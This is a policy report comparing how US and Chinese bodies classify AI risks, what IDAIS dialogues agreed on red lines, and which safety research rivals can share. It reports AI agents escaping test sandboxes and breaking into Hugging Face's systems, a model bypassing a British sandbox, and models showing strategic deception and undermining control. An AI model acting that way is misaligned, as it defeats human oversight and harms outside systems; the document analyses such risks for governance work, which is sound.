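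The risk framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI is narrower, covering only capabilities that could cause extreme harm. In July 2025, the lab tested 18 language models across seven areas of risk. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE, says the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. It adds that leading American developers have reported similar problems.

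These areas resemble the ones American companies use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, says there is consensus on three threats: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this list and notes that the companies' own frameworks generally test for certain dangerous capabilities.

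The American government's closest counterpart to TC260's framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It describes the qualities that a trustworthy system should have, and a risk is in effect a lack of one of them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's definitions of these qualities. Reliability means performing as required without failure, and robustness means maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. Transparency is the extent to which users can get information about a system and its outputs.

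NIST's framework gives little idea of what American officials currently worry about most. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of access, and the main concern is cybersecurity. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a security-policy centre in Geneva, describes the order and notes that a California law requires companies to report serious safety incidents, including some involving loss of control.

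Officials in both countries use similar computing thresholds to identify frontier models. GCSP reports that TC260's framework has a separate tier for systems trained with about 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or calculations. A bipartisan American bill, which its sponsors published in draft in June 2026, would use a comparable threshold. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure for general models. The two governments could therefore discuss roughly the same set of models even if they classified the risks differently.

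### One incident in five classifications

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, did part of the same thing in August when it got past the limits of a British government sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. To compare the two countries' classifications, suppose that a single agent leaves its sandbox and enters another company's systems without being told to.

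In the MIT repository's causal scheme, the AI system caused the incident. If the agent broke in to complete its task, the break-in also counts as intentional, even though the developer never wanted it, because it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The timing category depends on whether the model had already been released, since developers test models both before and after release.

The same incident belongs in at least two of the repository's subdomains: AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals, and AI possessing dangerous capabilities. The repository puts cyberattacks under malicious actors, so that category does not fit an incident in which no person acted maliciously.

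The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar problem. The break-in is a malfunction, and Xiao treats the Hugging Face case as an unexpected AI failure, but she covers AI-enabled cyber incidents mainly under misuse. If the official dialogue followed her plan, one group might discuss why the agent escaped while another discussed how to protect the systems it attacked.

The break-in would probably count as an inherent risk under TC260's 2026 framework. MIRI reports that TC260 lists deception and autonomous disobedience as risks of the model, and covers industry reports of systems breaking containment. The 2025 version fits the break-in less well because its loss-of-control scenario involved a leap in intelligence and a struggle with humanity, and an agent can break into a company without either.

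Shanghai AI Lab's tests measure what a model might do, so they are not designed to classify an incident after it happens. A result showing that the model was good at deceiving could have served as a warning, but an agent can leave a sandbox through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. Under NIST's scheme, the break-in would probably count as a reliability failure. That description is odd if the agent completed its task, unless the task required it to stay inside the sandbox.

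| Scheme | How it divides risks | Where the break-in belongs | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | By cause and by subject | Caused by AI; conflicting goals or dangerous capabilities | Cyberattacks come under malicious actors |
| International AI Safety Report | Misuse, malfunction, systemic risks | Malfunction | Xiao discusses cyber incidents mainly under misuse |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Inherent, application and derivative risks | Probably inherent | Damage to the other company may also be an application risk |
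| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | By dangerous capability | Deception, if the agent used it | The tests measure capabilities, not incidents |
| NIST framework | By the qualities a system should have | Lack of reliability | The agent may have completed its task |

Despite these differences, Chinese and American officials would probably agree that the incident involved some loss of control. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, has warned of frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack outside systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

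The two governments could disagree about whether an AI incident was an accident. Xiao points out that one country could mistake an unintended cyber action by the other's AI for a deliberate attack. To prevent this, an incident report would need to explain whether a person ordered the action, what the agent was trying to do and whether its operators could have stopped it. The governments could exchange these facts without first agreeing on how to classify the incident.

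### Defining the same words separately

The Brookings and Tsinghua CISS teams have written parallel glossaries that address differences in vocabulary one term at a time. Each team draws on its own country's sources. Brookings relies heavily on Defense Department documents. The Chinese team uses military dictionaries, national technical standards and a paper that China submitted to the United Nations.

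Their entries on autonomous weapons show why this is useful. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) instead repeats China's official division of such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

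- It is lethal.
- It needs no human control at any stage of its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns and expands its functions beyond what humans can predict.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes a lethal drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch. The Chinese definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon does not, because the drone lacks at least one of the required characteristics. A Chinese promise to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons would therefore cover far fewer weapons than an American might assume.

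The two teams also define transparency differently. Brookings defines it as the extent to which people can get information about an AI system they are dealing with. Tsinghua CISS says people should be able to understand how a system makes decisions and uses data, but adds that transparency must not harm national interests. American agencies also keep secrets, but the American team did not include secrecy in its definition. Under the Chinese definition, a developer could withhold worrying test results for reasons of national interest and still claim to be transparent.

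Brookings added a single term on 20 January 2026. It was almost certainly "loss of control", because Tsinghua CISS posted its own entry on that term the same day. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the CISS entry, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. He worked from the ordinary meaning of "control" and from the 2025 version of TC260's framework.

Tsinghua CISS uses "loss of control" to cover both AI systems that pursue the wrong goal and terrorists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It counts the second case as loss of control over dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* would classify that case as misuse, because the AI system may be doing exactly what its user wants. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to work on loss of control but bring plans for different problems.

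Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law, overall control and effective control. A state has overall control of an armed group if it supports the group and helps plan its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. By analogy, a company testing an agent might have overall control of it but not effective control of a break-in that nobody ordered. The distinction could help in deciding who is responsible, though neither government has adopted it for AI.

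### Do official documents name the same risks?

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most careful comparison discussed here. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents, which they read in the original languages. They labeled each relevant passage with the risk or policy it concerned, building on earlier work that had sorted government and company documents into a common list of risks. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 from Chinese documents and 189 from American ones.

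Two authors then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed any differences in their ratings until they agreed. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there was partial agreement with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

Overlap was strong on lack of transparency to users and poor reliability. It was moderate on robustness, bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and the difficulty of explaining how a model works, and weak only on privacy. The two countries agreed less about policy than about risk, with weak overlap on several measures, including risk assessments, liability and information disclosure.

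The moderate score for dangerous capabilities hides some large differences. The state-linked institute CAICT tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but this was one of more than 20 items, and CAICT classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order focused on how much more AI would help someone make a weapon than information already on the internet would. A model that refuses to name a dangerous chemical might pass the Chinese test but still help a skilled person produce it.

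The two countries also view persuasion differently. GCSP lists large-scale manipulation as one of four risks that "nobody disputes", alongside cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act unpredictably. But Siddiqui and colleagues found widespread American concern about AI's persuasive abilities and only limited recognition of them as a dangerous capability in China. Chinese regulators do worry about algorithms that could mobilise the public. An American company might test whether a chatbot can change a user's mind, while a Chinese regulator would worry more about many users acting together as a result.

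The study represents American thinking less well than Chinese thinking. It used documents from only three American companies, and 161 of the 189 American quotations came from the executive branch. Many were from Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded after the authors had finished their analysis. The study also did not formally measure how consistently different readers marked the passages. None of the eight authors lists an institution in China, so Chinese researchers might have judged some of the overlaps differently.

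An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), examined public statements by experts and officials. Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "existential risk" in Chinese and used a similar procedure in English. They found concern in both countries about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that the default result of such an explosion would be catastrophic.

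Wasil and Durgin looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. Their study therefore shows that influential people in China took these risks seriously by 2024, but not how many did or whether they considered them more urgent than other problems.

### Do the two governments worry about the same risks?

Chan (2026) argues in the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry mostly about political and social risks. They don't want AI to create deepfakes of political leaders, say the wrong things about Taiwan, endanger children or help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. China's rules, including the tests that most new public models must pass, generally target such risks.

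Chan thinks the main reason is that the two countries have different views of how AI will develop. Leading American companies expect recursive self-improvement to speed up progress, perhaps soon, until people can no longer control it. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and believe this point is still far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and are more interested in reliable supply chains and getting businesses to use AI.

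A 2024 TC260 standard supports Chan's view of Chinese priorities. In it, TC260 told companies to treat models that can deceive people or copy themselves "with caution", but did not say how. The rules on political content were much more precise. Companies had to suspend access for any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day, as Wasil and Durgin report, which an inspector could easily check. TC260 also mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of the standard, but removed the reference from a later draft, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

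Brian Tse of Concordia AI is more optimistic. He told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them, according to The Standard. This is compatible with Chan's argument, since Tse is talking about experts and Chan mainly about policymakers. Experts can agree on the risks without having the power to decide which ones regulators address first.

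Chan's comparison also makes the two governments look further apart than they may be. For the American side he relies largely on the leaders of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The American government's priorities are different from theirs. Trump's June order is mainly about cybersecurity, and Chan identifies cybersecurity and loss of control as the two large-scale AI risks now receiving special attention in China.

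Priorities may also reflect each country's interests. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as essential partners in controlling the danger. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" likewise supports its claim that a few countries should not monopolise it. Both points are plausible, but a risk may be real even if talking about it helps a company's business or a country's diplomacy.

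Chinese policy has begun to change since the 2024 studies. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard reports that their rules require developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents. In September, TC260 wrote in the preface to its framework that recursive self-improvement is already visible, which fits poorly with Chan's claim that Chinese policymakers consider the danger remote. But the preface is not binding, and the framework also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

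China's planned mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents should show more clearly how seriously the government takes loss of control. Tse says it would be the first of its kind in the world. If it includes specific tests for whether an agent can leave a sandbox or resist being shut down, China's national rules on this danger will be stricter than Trump's order, which provides for voluntary testing. Chan's account will look much stronger if the standard deals mostly with what agents say to their users.

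## What have Chinese and American scientists agreed on when they meet?

Leading AI scientists from China and the United States agree that some AI capabilities should be off limits, and that developers should have to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. They have set out these views mainly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held five times between October 2023 and April 2026. The statements they sign there do not bind any government or company. Between meetings, the scientists have added some demands and quietly dropped others.

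### Oxford and Beijing: drawing red lines

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Berkeley centre that helped organise the event. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says the meeting was at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the British government's summit there soon afterwards.

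Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT. The signatories asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require outside audits. They also wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of any system that crossed a red line, but did not say what the red lines were. They added that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

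The English text describes AI safety as "a global public good", while the Chinese text calls it a common interest of the whole world (全球的共同利益). A common interest means only that everyone wants the same thing, whereas economists use "public good" for something that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay.

In March 2024 the group met at a hotel in Beijing, with Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and specified the red lines. There are five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

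- **Replication and improvement:** an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** it should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** it should not make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** it should not be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
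- **Deception:** it should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Most of these lines concern what a system can do, so a regulator could step in before any harm occurred. But someone then has to show that a system lacks an ability, which is harder than showing that it has one. The scientists put this burden on developers and acknowledged that researchers still had to work out the tests. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave plenty of room for disagreement. The line on self-improvement still allows a company to use its AI to help build a better one, as long as people approve and take part.

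To enforce the red lines, the scientists proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on whether its rules met an international standard. An international audit would check the rules, but the scientists did not say who would run it. The proposal was much stronger than anything in the Oxford statement.

The organisers list 25 signatories to the Beijing red lines in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Thirteen came from Chinese institutions or companies and only three from American universities. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research both signed, but nobody from a leading American AI company did. The red lines are therefore better evidence of what senior Chinese researchers would accept than of what Americans would.

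### Venice: safety as a public good

In September 2024 the scientists met in Venice and asked governments to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI's capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that safety is a global public good because the risks are global. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to keep a powerful model under control, for example, Americans would benefit too. This time the Chinese version used the economists' term for a global public good (全球公共产品).

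The scientists wanted each country to have an authority that could respond to AI emergencies, and an international body to bring these authorities together. They also introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is approaching a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but if a model exceeded it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do. A safety case is a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe.

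The Venice group also asked for research into ways to verify claims about AI safety. Governments would first check developers and might later check each other, using independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Chinese and American scientists thus both signed a text describing how foreigners might check their own country's claims about its AI.

There are two versions of the Venice statement. In the copy held by Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, the signatories want new safety funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, printed a version that sets the target at a third. One is presumably an earlier draft. If Gardels printed the draft, the scientists softened their most measurable demand before publishing.

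Gardels also calls the Venice statement the first consensus among scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, although the English text from Oxford had used the same phrase a year earlier. Al-Sibai complains in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment* that the statement is relatively vague about the risks. That is fair if the statement is read alone, but it refers back to the Beijing red lines, which are more specific.

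### Shanghai and London: from deception to misuse

Earlier statements had described loss of control mostly as a future danger. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists said that some existing systems already had "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and cited several examples of AI deception as evidence. The signatories included Yao, Hinton, Russell and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua.

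The scientists asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards. They also wanted "verifiable" red lines, an international body to coordinate how countries check them, and more research into systems that are safe by design. The emphasis on verification began at the Venice meeting, but the scientists now applied it to the red lines. They did not claim that any system had crossed the line on deception set at the Beijing meeting, which a system would cross only by consistently misleading people about its dangers.

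In April 2026 the scientists met at the Royal Society in London and shifted their focus from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in English and Chinese. The scientists warned that within a year, groups or individuals with very little capacity of their own would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They expected AI-assisted biological attacks to follow more slowly.

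Their requests were more practical than before:

- Governments and developers should set thresholds for cyber capabilities that trigger testing and delayed release, and make them legally binding.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to a model, so that they can repair software before attackers can use the same model to break into it.
- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, should remove the most dangerous biological information from the training data.
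- Governments should coordinate mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

The London statement does not mention red lines. In 2024 the scientists had said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later they said that some frontier systems could already perform operations that used to take specialists weeks, and asked developers to control who could use them. Access controls are what one would ask for if the cyber red line had failed, though the scientists never announced that it had. The statement also omits the target of a third of research budgets. The scientists wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models, whereas in Venice they had proposed an international body to oversee safety measures.

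The two language versions also differ. In English, the stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", and in Chinese they are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a mistake in translating large numbers. The difference in how they define "non-state actors" could matter more. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese one covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a government would probably count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

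### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus only sets research priorities, so it asks much less of governments than the IDAIS statements do. The researchers who signed the first version, in 2025, divided the work into three areas. One of these, assessment, includes working out when a risk is serious enough to require intervention, and testing for dangerous behaviour, such as an AI operating outside human control, as Euronews (2025) reports. According to The Decoder, it also includes "uplift studies", which examine whether AI makes malicious users significantly more effective.

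The development area is about building trustworthy systems. Researchers specify the behaviour they want, design a system to produce it, and then verify that it does. Specifying behaviour is difficult because even a small error can lead a model to exploit loopholes in its instructions or deceive people. The remaining area, control, is about monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

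Xue Lan told Euronews that rivals might share such work because governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries", which are not in their own interest. The comparison works well for accidents that cross borders, but less well for research that could also make a rival's AI more capable, where a government may prefer to accept some risk of an accident abroad.

Singapore organised a second exchange in May 2026, which led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Its stated purpose is to get governments and companies to invest in safety research, so that safety keeps up with AI capabilities. Contributors speak for themselves, not their employers. They include researchers from Fudan University, Zhejiang University, Japan's AI safety institute and Huawei, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions. A research agenda probably attracts such a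 wide group partly because nobody who signs it has to give anything up. An agreement on what to study is still useful, but it is weaker than one on what to prohibit.

### How the organisers run a meeting

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, helped start IDAIS. Two of the people involved, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI, which protects it from one conflict of interest, although some signatories of its statements work for such companies.

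The organisers generally bring the scientists together before the policymakers arrive. In Venice, the participants spent the first day discussing subjects such as early-warning thresholds and verification, and the statement was based on those discussions. The scientists presented it to policymakers and other experts who joined them on the second day. In Beijing, too, the scientists agreed on the red lines before they met officials. This order lets scientists write what they think without needing a ministry's approval for each sentence. But the separation isn't complete, because former politicians and diplomats also sign. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, and Fu Ying of CISS has signed three of the statements.

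The organisers publish the statements but not the discussions. After the Beijing meeting they reported that senior Chinese officials had "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, without naming the officials or their ministries. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* does name business guests, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. Anonymity probably makes it easier for officials to come and speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether they did anything afterwards.

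The wording in Chinese and English needs more care than it seems to have received in London. Tsinghua AIR calls the English text the original and its Chinese text the official translation, so the participants apparently settled the wording in English. Drafting both versions together would have been slower, but someone would then have had to decide whether hackers hired by a government count as non-state actors.

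Between meetings, the organisers keep in touch with the Chinese participants. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that in March 2026, a few weeks before the London dialogue, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety with Yao and others. Such visits help to maintain relationships, but a public record of what governments and companies have done about each demand would be more useful. The organisers' history of the dialogues does not include one.

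In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the same two institutions keep meeting and write separate definitions. These definitions attract less attention than a declaration signed by Turing Award winners, but they show outsiders where the two teams differ. Readers of an IDAIS statement can't tell what the signatories argued about or which proposals they left out.

### Who do the signatories speak for?

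The signatories are more senior than most AI researchers, and many are deans, directors or founders. They are probably also more worried, because the organisers invite them to a dialogue about extreme risks, and people who think those risks are exaggerated have little reason to come. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the series' website, lists 32 signatories for Shanghai. Seven of them, including Heide and the head of FAR.AI, had also signed all three earlier statements.

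Some equally prominent scientists disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not join them in October 2026 when about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee the containment of advanced AI. He has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks, according to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The 400 signatories are a small part of the field, and a survey of researchers in both countries would show much more reliably whether their views are typical.

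Gardels responds that the scientists who invented the technology fear it more than the people now selling it do, and that only a disinterested group with inside knowledge of it can counter the influence of money and national security. He compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. He credits those conferences with influencing several arms control treaties. The signatories' expertise is a good reason to listen to them, but it does not make them representative. "Disinterested" is also too strong, since the Beijing signatories included the head of Zhipu AI.

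It is harder to judge whether the Chinese signatories can speak independently of the state. Several are close to it. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi help to lead CnAISDA, as MIRI notes, and two signatories in Shanghai worked at the state-linked CAICT. After the Beijing meeting, Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the presence of Chinese officials as a sign of tacit government support. The meeting almost certainly had official permission, but officials can permit a discussion without agreeing with its conclusions, and even the organisers claimed only that officials were enthusiastic.

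The Chinese scientists have sometimes gone further than their government. In October 2023 they signed a statement that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades, almost a year before TC260 published its first, more cautious safety framework. By July 2025 such warnings were no longer unusual among well-connected Chinese experts. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to the *Special Edition* of Concordia's newsletter on the July AI conference in Shanghai. The scientists therefore seem to have some freedom to raise new dangers, at least those that come from the technology.

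They have not tested that freedom by criticising the Chinese state. The statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London do not mention censorship or the military use of AI, nor do they mention American export controls on chips, which many Chinese scientists presumably resent. Leaving out such subjects lets both sides sign, but it limits the statements to AI risks for which neither government is directly to blame.

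People may also disagree about how to apply the general wording. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the CISS website, Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before a system is deployed. But Dong thinks it is naive to expect verification to take politics out of technology, because people still have to choose where to draw the red lines and where to get the test data. For example, if a Chinese model failed a test whose questions came from an American laboratory, the developer could accept every red line and still reject the result.

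### Has anyone acted on the statements?

Zhang, one of the four founders, says that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. He did not name a particular law or policy when he said this in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Five months later, CnAISDA called for such thresholds in Paris. The same people were involved in both, so they probably brought the idea with them. This shows that the signatories act on their own proposals when they have an institution to work through, but not that they persuaded anyone new. CnAISDA also has no power to impose a threshold on a developer.

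On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and others released voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, adding frontier risks and international cooperation to a version from December 2024. The commitments clearly overlap with the dialogue but probably did not result from it, since such a document takes more than a day to draft and agree on. More likely, the same institutions were working on both at once.

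There is less sign of action by the companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, both signed the Venice statement, in which the scientists asked developers to submit safety cases and accept independent audits. Their signatures do not commit their companies to do either. Half of China's leading developers do not publish safety test results with their releases, and a safety case requires far more. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, while the scientists in London had asked for legally binding rules.

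The organisers have never promised quick results. At Ditchley Park, the participants set out to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation, and the dialogues have done reasonably well by that standard. The scientists seem less satisfied. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter calling for an international body and a registry of serious security incidents. They had already asked for an international body and incident reporting in Venice two years before.

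## Can safety research be shared without helping a rival?

Chinese and American researchers can share some kinds of safety research at little risk to either country. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a common rule for reporting AI accidents, for example. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon are riskier to share, because writing them requires knowing how to make the weapon and how to get the best performance out of the model. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical safety research and concluded that verification and shared protocols suit cooperation between rivals better than infrastructure and evaluations do. They assessed only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so we can't tell from their comparison which projects are most worth doing.

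### Why safety research can be dual use

Knowledge is dual use if it helps make AI safer but also helps build more dangerous or strategically valuable capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Raters can mark down an answer because it is dangerous or because it misses the point of the question, so the same training makes a model both better behaved and more useful.

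*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warns that giving a rival safety methods would reduce the risk of accidents but also help it build better systems, including military ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also works for any set of values. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer can use it to make a model respect freedom and equality or follow Communist Party ideology.

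Other safety research helps developers less directly. A test of a model's hacking skills can also be used to train a model to hack better. Interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, according to RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government. More efficient designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting advanced chips.

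How much a joint project gives away depends on what is already public. Researchers published the basic RLHF method years ago, so a project that used it would reveal little. Unpublished ways of improving the feedback are more sensitive, and Guest and Williams cite them as an example of work that makes models both safer and more capable.

### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

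- **Advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere.** Joint work might improve AI in general, including abilities that can do harm. This could be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone.
- **Advancing the rival's capabilities in particular.** A country that is ahead could lose some of its lead if its partner learns more from the project than it does.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** To estimate what an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
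- **Giving a partner the chance to do harm.** A partner might hide a backdoor in shared software, or misuse computers that the other side provided for the project.

They then rate each area of research for each risk:

| Area | Dangerous capabilities everywhere | Rival's capabilities | Sensitive information | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
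| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. The check does not usually improve the model, and the two sides can agree beforehand what it will reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

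Verification can still expose secrets, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems. A partner who helps design the check could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. Joint development has the advantage that a government is more likely to trust a check its own experts helped design. But much of the technology isn't ready. For instance, mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification don't yet work for language models.

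Protocols are written procedures, such as what a company should do if a model crosses a danger threshold. They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Some companies have already accepted shared protocols. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the safety pledges that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

The main danger with protocols is political. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of their own. Bucknall and colleagues say this lets China justify making foreign companies that operate there follow telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted. They consider such abuse an exception.

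Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a harmful model, although partners who share the cluster are more likely to notice such misuse. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect is much less risky to share, because it doesn't have to contain any secret test questions.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, so a good one must get the model to do its best. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers have since built that instruction into some reasoning models. A rival that learns a new technique like this from a joint test can use it to improve its own models. Tests for weapons knowledge also require specialist knowledge of weapons, unlike tests for false or biased answers.

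The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and none is higher than "moderate". They also cover very broad areas, so individual projects may not fit them. For example, sharing a test for false answers is probably safer than jointly designing a verification device for advanced chips, even though evaluations score worse than verification overall. Two of the 22 authors work for the Safe AI Forum and a third, Bengio, co-founded its dialogues, so the group may be more favourable to cooperation than most security officials.

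### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing research by Jeffrey Ding, explain that both countries saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough to describe without giving away secrets about the weapons.

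RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, and this hindered sharing the locks with them, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also worried that if Pakistan's leaders had better control over their weapons, they might keep them closer to ready for launch, which could raise the overall danger.

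RAND concludes from this that American and Chinese AI experts should meet now, even if they do little more than get to know one another, so that closer cooperation is possible later. The advice is sensible, but three cases are weak support for it. In Pakistan's case, it is hard to know whether the lack of contact mattered more than the fear of higher readiness.

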